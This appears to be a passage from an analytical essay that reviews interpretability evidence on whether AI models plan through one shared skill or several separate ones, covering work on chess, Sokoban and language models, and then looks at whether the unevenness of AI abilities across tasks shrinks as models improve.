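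Systems at opposite ends of Gillen's spectrum, from memorised plans to planning on the spot, can make identical moves, so researchers have to look inside a model to tell whether it has one shared planning skill or several separate ones. If the skill is shared, some of the same components should represent the goal and the coming steps whether the model is planning a proof, a shopping trip or an attack in chess. Disabling those components should spoil all three plans but leave the model's grammar and factual knowledge intact. Replacing the goal they represent should change each plan to suit the new goal. If the skills are separate, each of these interventions should affect only one domain.

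### Reading and changing a network's activity

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. To find out what the activations represent, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as what the network will do several steps later.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, even though the task needs no planning. Probes can also detect information in the activations that the network never uses.

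Researchers therefore also change the activations and see how the output changes. They can set some activations to zero, add a pattern that represents something else, or copy in activations from a run on a different input (activation patching).

### Looking ahead in chess

An early result came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program for searching through moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network.

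In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until later. To test this, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on the changed version. They then copied the activations from that run into the original run, one square at a time.

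Patching the square where the player's next move would land had an average effect big enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential of the other squares on each board, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, had an average effect that would cut it only to about 37 percent. A probe could also read the player's next move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

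The researchers selected difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, so the results don't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found that Leela's look-ahead depends heavily on the position. Leela could process information up to seven moves ahead. It used similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves, which is a kind of sharing, but only within chess.

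Leela can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the end. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was still working, but the last layers favoured safer moves, and most of the right moves involved sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

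This resembles the interference between processes that Millière and Rathkopf describe. If such interference also affects planning in language models, a shared planning mechanism could produce good plans in every domain, but stronger habits could override those plans in some of them. In that case, the model would not need to be taught to plan.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

The clearest demonstration that researchers can find and change a plan inside a network comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how the game works. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the player would step there, whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. Together,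 the predictions mapped the routes the network was going to take.

As the network worked, it extended routes on the map forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes replaced a short route that was blocked with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, the map predicted its later moves more accurately.

Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never goes here" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the network's last layer made the player take the long route and finish the level in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for random patterns of similar strength. In levels where the aim was to make a box take the long route,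 the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

This kind of intervention could settle the question about language models, but here it was tested in only one game. The researchers also found signs of planning in a network of the same design in Mini PacMan, which shows that similar training can produce planning more than once, but not that one network can use the same planner for two games. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

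### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models are harder to interpret, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so two tasks that activate the same neuron may have nothing else in common. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this by building a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The substitute produces roughly the same activity using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their conclusions by changing activity in the original model.

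Researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and gave it the opening line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. These features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

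Choosing an ending and writing towards it is steering on a very small scale. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned the other poems, or the researchers' substitute model may have lacked the right features.

### Different circuits for different plans

Hanna and Ameisen come closest to testing whether a language model reuses its planning mechanism. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a model that is going to say "accountant" after "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" first.

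In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was right. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and turning them off made the model worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the activity of these features by five helped the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models with answers they had got wrong, so these models seem to have a weak version of the same mechanism.

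The same models worked differently on couplets, showing little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused the models to look back at the first line for the sound to match. When Hanna and Ameisen injected a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it about 40 percent of the time, but the words leading up to it didn't fit the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

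Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities", because each model learns to plan where planning most improves its predictions. This is direct evidence for the separate-skills view, at least in small models. The successful mechanisms follow a common pattern, in which a feature for the planned word activates other features that choose the words before it, but separate mechanisms can follow the same pattern without sharing any parts.

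Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, seem to disagree, because they call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on rhymes and on questions with one-word answers. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in the other, then added this difference to the activations at the end of a new line. Steering one model towards rhymes with "light" changed its next line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The same method changed the models' answers to questions, along with the "a" or "an" before them.

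However, "universal" here means that every model the researchers tested plans in this sense. They calculated a separate pattern for each pair of rhymes and each pair of answers, so the results don't show that one mechanism handles both tasks. Different models may also handle the same task differently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about a coming rhyme appears at the line break in larger models from three families, but its strength and the layers that contain it vary substantially between them.

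All of this evidence concerns small models and plans a few words long. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. In pretraining, it continues from the correct text even after a bad guess. Today's leading models have had far more reinforcement learning, so their planning may be less piecemeal.

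### What a shared mechanism would look like

Lindsey and colleagues did find a clear case of a shared mechanism, in arithmetic. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The same feature is active when Claude predicts the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements. Claude also uses it in academic citations, to predict that volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

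No published work from 2026 seems to have done the equivalent for planning across unrelated domains. Researchers would have to find components that link a goal to the steps before it in one domain, such as poetry, and then change them while the model plans a delivery route or repairs a program. The "rabbit" features aren't suitable because they represent rabbits, not planning. The "green" feature that worked in the poems also responds to the word "green" in ordinary text.

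The global workspace described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is a more promising place to look. The paper reports that language models have a small set of internal representations that the models can describe, control and use for flexible reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that each pattern in this set corresponds to a word the model may be considering without writing it. The workspace developed during training without anyone designing it.

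The researchers find these patterns with the Jacobian lens. It estimates how small changes in a middle layer would affect later output, then averages the results over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe a version that discards the noisiest data and more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

This workspace makes the shared-skill view somewhat more plausible, because a shared planner could use it to hold its goal and next steps. But separate planners for different subjects could also use the same workspace. The evidence for a shared planner would be stronger if the same components acted on the workspace's contents when the subject changed.

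### A lower layer learned in part

A third possibility is that a mechanism serves many tasks but is itself uneven. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how training can produce something like this in very small networks of about 40,000 parameters.

Tsiokos built a task with two layers. Each board has five slots, and four records each put a weight into one of them. The lower layer is adding up the weights in each slot. The upper layer is predicting whether slot 1's total will be low, medium or high on the next board, which depends on its totals so far. Tsiokos trained networks only on the upper layer, then used probes to see how much of the lower layer they had learned. In a second version, the prediction could depend on any of the five slots.

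| Task | Slots | Totals a probe could read before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only slot 1 matters | Slot 1 | 26–37% | 97–98% |
| Only slot 1 matters | Slots 2 to 5 | 24–37% | 5–10% |
| Any slot can matter | All five | 20–37% | 88–95% |

Training made the totals easy to read where the upper layer needed them and made the other totals harder to read than before. A more flexible probe could still read about 38 percent of those other totals, so they hadn't necessarily disappeared.

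The networks also did not always use the totals they had worked out. Tsiokos trained some networks to report the totals as well as make the prediction. These networks often worked out a total well enough to report it but still misread the board. Feeding the reported totals into the prediction reduced the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17.

If large models learn in a similar way, a shared steering skill might develop only as far as training requires. For instance, a model trained mostly on programs might become good at revising a plan after an error message but remain poor at noticing that customers have lost interest. Its single mechanism would have gaps, so its results would look much like those of a model with separate skills. Tsiokos leaves the question of whether larger systems behave this way to future experiments.

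### The limits of current explanations

The methods that would find a shared planner in a leading model are still incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the examples they published are the successes. But Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that neurons looked tangled mostly because of fixable problems with early networks and tools. If this working hypothesis is right, finding the same neurons at work in two kinds of planning would be much better evidence of a shared skill than most researchers have assumed.

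Two leading teams have nevertheless moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of that reasoning can be detected only by examining the model's internals.

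## Will the unevenness shrink as models improve?

Nobody can yet examine the inner workings of a leading model well enough to tell whether it has one planner or many. It is much easier to compare each generation of models with the one before. If the weak areas are catching up, how they catch up might show whether a shared skill is driving the progress.

Shrinking unevenness can mean that the gaps between a model's scores on different tasks get smaller, that the model falls below human level on fewer tasks, or that it fails less often where its users expect it to succeed. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose people score 50 percent on each of two tests, an old model scores 45 and 30 percent, and its successor scores 95 and 55 percent. The gap between the tests has grown from 15 points to 40, yet the new model scores higher than people on both. Unexpected failures also depend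 on what users know about the model. Someone who knows that a model misreads clocks won't ask it to read one, so unexpected failures can become rarer even if the model hasn't improved.

### Measuring the gaps

Morris and colleagues proposed their jaggedness index, J, partly to track changes from one model to the next. J is the spread of a model's z-scores, which measure how far the model is from the human average on each task. With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z-scores. The first two rows of this table come from Morris and colleagues, and the last two apply their formula to imaginary models.

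| Model | Mathematics (z-score) | Visual puzzles (z-score) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores on both tests | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 11.7 out of 15 in mathematics, perfect on puzzles | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0 |

Gemini's score on the puzzles rose from 41 to 75 percent between the two versions, and J fell by about 0.6. But J was almost certain to fall if the puzzle score improved much. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.2 out of 15 in mathematics, so a successor could raise its mathematics z-score by at most about 0.5, while it could raise its puzzle z-score by up to 2.6.

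The ceiling also prevents J from reaching zero for a perfect model. Full marks are 2.5 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles, which leaves J at 0.47. A model with perfect puzzle scores could bring J to zero only by getting worse at mathematics. By contrast, a model far above people on every task would have a J of zero, however unequal its abilities, because Morris and colleagues cap the z-scores.

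The choice of scale can even determine whether the unevenness appears to shrink or grow. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an online essay, warns that equal increases in a score don't necessarily reflect equal increases in ability. For example, suppose a model's success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent on one task and from 90 to 99 percent on another. The gap between the success rates shrinks from 40 percentage points to 19, but the failure rate on the weaker task goes from 5 times that on the stronger task to 20 times.

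### Two models and ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 across a broader set of abilities. It scored each model in ten domains, taken from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, on a scale where a well-educated adult would get 100 percent.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
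| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 27% | 57% |

The average score more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and GPT-5 reached the adult level in two domains where GPT-4 had fallen short. The standard deviation across the domains rose from 26.9 to 31.3 points, though it fell relative to the average.

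The growth comes from one domain, long-term memory storage, because neither model could learn something new and keep it. Without that domain, the standard deviation would have fallen slightly, from 26.7 to 26.2 points. Over the same period, the score for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes planning and adapting to feedback, rose from 0 to 70 percent. This is roughly what we would expect if steering skill was improving while memory, one of its inputs, wasn't. However, on-the-spot reasoning also includes deduction and guessing what other people think, so its score doesn't measure steering alone. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and software can now make up for some of a model's missing memory.

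Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets excellence in one domain make up for total failure in another. Fourati instead calculates a range of averages of the ten scores, from the ordinary one to much stricter ones in which the weakest domains count most, and combines the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 percent (Fourati's figure for the simple average) to 24 percent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 percent.

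One of the stricter averages is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5 scores 16 percent. If a developer raised only GPT-5's memory storage score, from 0 to 30 percent, the simple average would rise by three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 percent. The apparent size of the improvement therefore depends on which average is used, and the rise in the geometric mean also depends heavily on the arbitrary number that replaces zero.

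### Six generations of Gemini

More recent results show the gaps closing. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave nine tests to six Gemini models. Two of the tests pose similar algebra problems in different forms. Each describes or shows balanced scales with coloured shapes on them, and the model has to work out which shapes would balance another scale. The table gives scores in percent, and its last column gives the standard deviation across all nine tests.

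| Gemini model | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Completing visual patterns | Spotting what is missing from a picture | Working memory (average of four tests) | Standard deviation, all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 | 54 | 19.4 |
| 1.5 Pro | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 | 69 | 20.0 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 | 82 | 16.6 |
| 2.5 Pro | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 | 97 | 15.3 |
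| 3.0 Flash | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 3.1 Pro | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 8.1 |

Some of this convergence is a ceiling effect, because the newest model has perfect scores on all four memory tests. But in algebra, the gap between words and pictures widened from 15 points to 33, then closed completely. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues attribute the slower progress with pictures to a bias in the models' architecture towards language, but any such bias didn't stop the newest model from catching up.

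Supporters of the shared-skill view should also predict this when perception is the bottleneck, because a model that can already do the algebra should reach the same score in pictures once it can see them accurately. But solving equations isn't steering, and with both scores at 97 percent, a small remaining difference would be hard to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro also still gets one question in five wrong when it has to spot what is missing from a picture.

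Researchers have also studied whether the link between a model's scores on different tests is changing over time. Krakauer finds that, across four common benchmarks, a single factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later models seemed to differ along two lines, with some better at long searches for an answer and others at recalling facts. The last group had only four models, too few to confirm this.

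A correlation between benchmarks also doesn't measure the gaps between a model's abilities. If every model scored 50 points higher in mathematics than in reading clocks, the correlation would be perfect even though every model was very uneven. But correlations can show whether developers have a choice about which abilities to improve. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, finds that scores in programming and science rose together across 34 models from ten companies, with a correlation of 0.72. However, the strength of the link varied fivefold between companies, and DeepSeek switched from models relatively strong in science to models relatively strong in programming. A model's relative strengths seem to depend partly on what its developer decides to work on.

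### Why the gaps might last

Toner expects AI to stay uneven because different kinds of work present different obstacles. One obstacle, the lack of automatic checks outside fields like mathematics and programming, may even widen the gaps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but notes that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

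Another obstacle is giving models the context they need. A programmer can paste an entire code base into a model's input. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward websites and guidance documents, some of them out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email, call or message them. The work isn't intellectually demanding, but much of what the colleague knows has never been written down. A model that learned all of it would probably have to start again at another university.

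Some work also involves people who want the AI to fail. Scientists who use a model in their own laboratory are all on the same side, but a model that deals with the public will meet hackers and dishonest customers, and one that an army uses will face an enemy. Other work is partly physical. An event planner can do most of the job online but may do it worse without walking through the venue. Some laboratories that test new materials can already run themselves, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts by hand for an apparatus that once had a takeaway food container taped to it, and when the parts don't quite work, he builds different ones.

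Toner claims that some abilities may arrive years before others, and that a lot could happen in between. She doesn't conclude that AI will remain worse than people at the later ones, or that its effects will be small.

Some of these obstacles would hold back even an excellent steerer, who would still struggle without context or a body. A shortage of checkable results may stop a model from learning to steer in that kind of work at all. Trouble with opponents may reflect missing information, since a model can't know every trick in advance, but it may also reflect weak steering. Stockfish shows that coping with an opponent can be a central part of steering.

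### Filling in the holes

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) argues that scaling alone won't change the shape of a model's abilities. Gans pictures all possible tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answer at some randomly scattered points, and elsewhere it estimates the answer from the nearest of these points on each side. The right answers vary erratically along the line, so the estimates are least reliable in the middle of a wide gap. In a gap of length X, the average squared error is X/6.

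Gans explains the consequences with a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Its spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing it spends 80 percent of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, users run into a model's holes more often than you would expect from counting them. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer, but 80 percent of the walk is still on the longer spans.

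The same happens when the points are random. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average squared error over all tasks is 1/(3λ). Doubling the points from two to four per unit halves this error from 1/6 to 1/12, but the relative spread of the gaps stays the same.

This claim is about ratios, and other measures of unevenness do shrink in the model. On the bridge, the average error is 0.33 in the short spans and 1.33 in the long ones. After the engineers double the pylons, the averages fall to 0.17 and 0.67. The error in the long spans is still four times as large, but the difference between the two averages has halved.

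Failures to reach a fixed standard disappear even faster. Suppose an AI falls below human level on any task in a gap between known points that is more than twice the average length. If the known points are placed at random, about 41 percent of tasks are in such gaps. If human level stays fixed, doubling the number of known points reduces the share of tasks below human level to 9 percent, and doubling the number again reduces it to 0.3 percent. An AI that followed Gans's model could therefore keep the same relative unevenness while overtaking people on almost all tasks.

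The model also rules out by assumption much of what the shared-skill and separate-skills views disagree about. It estimates every answer from nearby known answers, so it has no general method that could work far from them. It also spreads the known answers over all tasks at the same average density, whereas developers concentrate on programming and mathematics. Gans acknowledges that uneven coverage would leave some areas difficult even for a very large model.

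### Competition for training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, trace unevenness to limits on training. Each training step changes a model by a limited amount, and most of the change goes to whatever improves the training score fastest. Using theory alone, they show that under certain assumptions, more training effort for one ability leaves less for the others, unless the abilities are linked, which they call coupling. Training one ability improves the other if the coupling is positive and harms it if the coupling is negative.

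As a simplified example, suppose a developer spends 80 units of effort on programming and 20 on business, and each unit raises the ability it is spent on by one point.

| Share of each gain that carries over | Gain in programming | Gain in business | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Half | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The same lopsided training can produce a very uneven model or a perfectly even one, depending on how much of what the model learns on some tasks carries over to others. The shared-skill and separate-skills views disagree about how much carries over, so limited training effort doesn't by itself show that unevenness will last.

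Shu and Wei predict that scaling up a model with the same narrow training objective will leave it uneven, and that adding objectives for neglected abilities will revive them. Testing this requires care because their definition of jaggedness measures how unequal the gains are, rather than how unequal the final scores are. Across the six Gemini models, algebra in pictures gained 67 points, while vocabulary gained only 4 because it started at 96 percent. These unequal gains made the final scores more equal, but they would count as jaggedness under Shu and Wei's formula.

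### Why the gaps might close

People's abilities change slowly, while models' scores keep rising. Even if a model remains worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks, it may eventually run one better than any person. *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick's essay in One Useful Thing, attributes this argument to Tomas Pueyo, who expects the growth of AI's abilities to outpace their unevenness.

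In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) believes the gap between models' best and worst performance is still growing, because the best keeps improving while every model still makes some basic mistakes. But he points out that by the time a very uneven model matches people at its weakest task, it will be far beyond them on average, so its worst performance is a late signal of its overall ability.

Coey also questions whether evolution gave people a lasting advantage in some tasks. Evolution favoured recognising faces, using language and working out what others are thinking, and AI has steadily caught up with people in all of these. Moravec's explanation of why such abilities are hard for machines, if right, seems to explain a delay rather than a permanent limit.

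Models have also improved at work that is hard to check and has no simple right answer. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models, released over about two years, on 615 questions that called for open-ended analysis. The average score rose from 63.9 percent for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2 percent for GPT-5.4, and the share of complete answers rose from 13.2 to 47.6 percent. More than half of the newest model's answers were still incomplete, and analysing a business case is much easier than making a profit. Kinniment and colleagues at METR also found in November 2026 that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks, not just at those a program can grade.

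The way researchers choose tests may also lead them to overestimate how long weaknesses last. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models are improving faster than the tests built to measure them. Once models do well on a test, researchers write a harder one, often around whatever the models still get wrong, as with Google DeepMind's simple questions. Someone who followed only the newest tests would keep seeing silly mistakes even if those mistakes were becoming much rarer.

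*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating a failed test on every new model, since abilities that one generation lacks have often appeared in the next. To measure whether the unevenness is shrinking, researchers would also need to keep using some old tests and choose new tasks without looking at which ones models fail.

### Could AI researchers repair AI's weaknesses?

The most ambitious argument that the unevenness will shrink is that AI will soon do AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner presents this as a common view that might be right. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses.

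AI already does some of this research. OpenAI's coding agents speed up the company's own work, and METR has published an independent assessment of how AI research is accelerating at Anthropic. But faster research could make models much better at mathematics and programming before it improves weak areas such as business and event planning.

To repair a weakness, an AI researcher would have to notice it, find a way to tell good work from bad, train the model and check that nothing else got worse. Telling good work from bad is the hardest step when there is no automatic check. Models don't yet seem good at this. In METR's recent tests, its researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. But models' skill at designing evaluations can improve too.

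Cheap AI labour could also make up for an inefficient training method. An engineer at Mechanize takes about a week to build each training environment. If AI agents could build them instead, a company might fix thousands of failures in the time it now takes to fix a few. The resulting model could be good at almost everything because it had practised almost everything, without having any general skill.

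If an AI system working as a researcher reliably found its own weaknesses in unfamiliar fields and worked out how to fix them, that would be strong evidence of a general steering skill, even if each repair taught only a narrow habit. The system would be doing on a large scale what Gillen expects of a good steerer.

### Small gaps, large bottlenecks

Mollick replies to Pueyo that even a small remaining weakness can stop AI from doing a whole job. Coey's model of work shows why by treating a job as a series of tasks that must all go well, so the probability of success is the product of the individual probabilities. If a language model does nine of ten tasks correctly 99 percent of the time and the tenth only half the time, it completes the job 46 percent of the time. Raising the nine strong tasks to 99.9 percent increases that only to 50 percent, while raising the weak task to 95 percent increases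 it to 87 percent.

One Useful Thing describes a case in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. The system screened more than 146,000 citations and did about 12 years of human work in two days. It was also more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. Although these limits caused less than 1 percent of the errors, a person still had to handle the cases they affected.

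A model that can't send email may still identify writing to someone as the right step. The bottleneck in the Cochrane case was access, so the case isn't evidence of poor steering. Other bottlenecks are outside the model. AI may find promising drugs ten times as fast, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait to see what happens to them.

A single bottleneck can also make progress look slower than it is. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the one problem that holds back an entire technical system. Mollick's example is presentation slides. Models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator, its software could draw each slide as a picture, and the slides suddenly improved even though the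 model's ability to summarise hadn't changed much. Progress of this kind comes in jumps, so a weakness that has lasted for years may disappear once a single problem is fixed.

Bottlenecks matter less if people can work around them. Coey notes that when a job is easy to split into tasks, a company can give each task to the person or the model, whichever does it better. An uneven model can then be very useful long before its worst ability reaches human level. Splitting the work is harder in jobs like that of Toner's grant manager, where the easy and difficult parts are mixed together.

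### What each outcome would imply

Neither lasting unevenness nor its disappearance would settle whether models have a shared steering skill. The reason for the outcome matters more:

| What happens to a weakness | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It lasts while the model lacks an input, such as memory or access | Compatible with a shared skill |
| It lasts even when the model has the inputs | Evidence for separate skills |
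| It goes away after training on that particular task | Little evidence either way |
| It goes away without training on that task or anything close to it | Evidence for a shared skill |

Long-term memory could belong in the first or second row. If models remained unable to store what they learn for another five years, they would keep failing at jobs that take months, but this would not weaken the shared-skill view. It would weaken the view if developers gave models good memories and the models still repeated plans that had failed.

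A higher score on a weak task may be poor evidence that a model's abilities are becoming more even. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial images of clocks. The models improved on familiar designs but still had trouble with distorted dials and thinner hands. If a developer kept adding pictures of every unusual clock, the score would eventually approach 100 percent, even though each addition might teach the model only about clocks that look like the new pictures. Reading a clock is perception rather than steering, but developers could also improve a model's handling of customers or suppliers one situation at a time.

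Closing the gaps would do little to support the uniform-skill view. That view already fails for today's models, and a future model could score equally high everywhere because it has a single general skill, because it has thousands of separate ones, or because the tests are too easy for it. The shared-skill view doesn't require the gaps to close completely. The planner LAMA, for example, uses one search method for every kind of planning puzzle and still does much better on some than on others.

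A developer could get clearer evidence by planning the repairs as an experiment. Suppose it identified 20 kinds of task in which a model had the necessary inputs but steered badly, chose ten at random for training, and kept everything resembling the other ten out of the training data. If the success rate rose from 30 to 80 percent on the trained tasks and stayed near 30 on the others, the separate-skills view would look much stronger. If the rate on the untrained tasks rose to 60 or 70 percent, and similar training in fields that require no steering didn't have the same effect, the improvement would be hard to explain without a skill that the tasks share.
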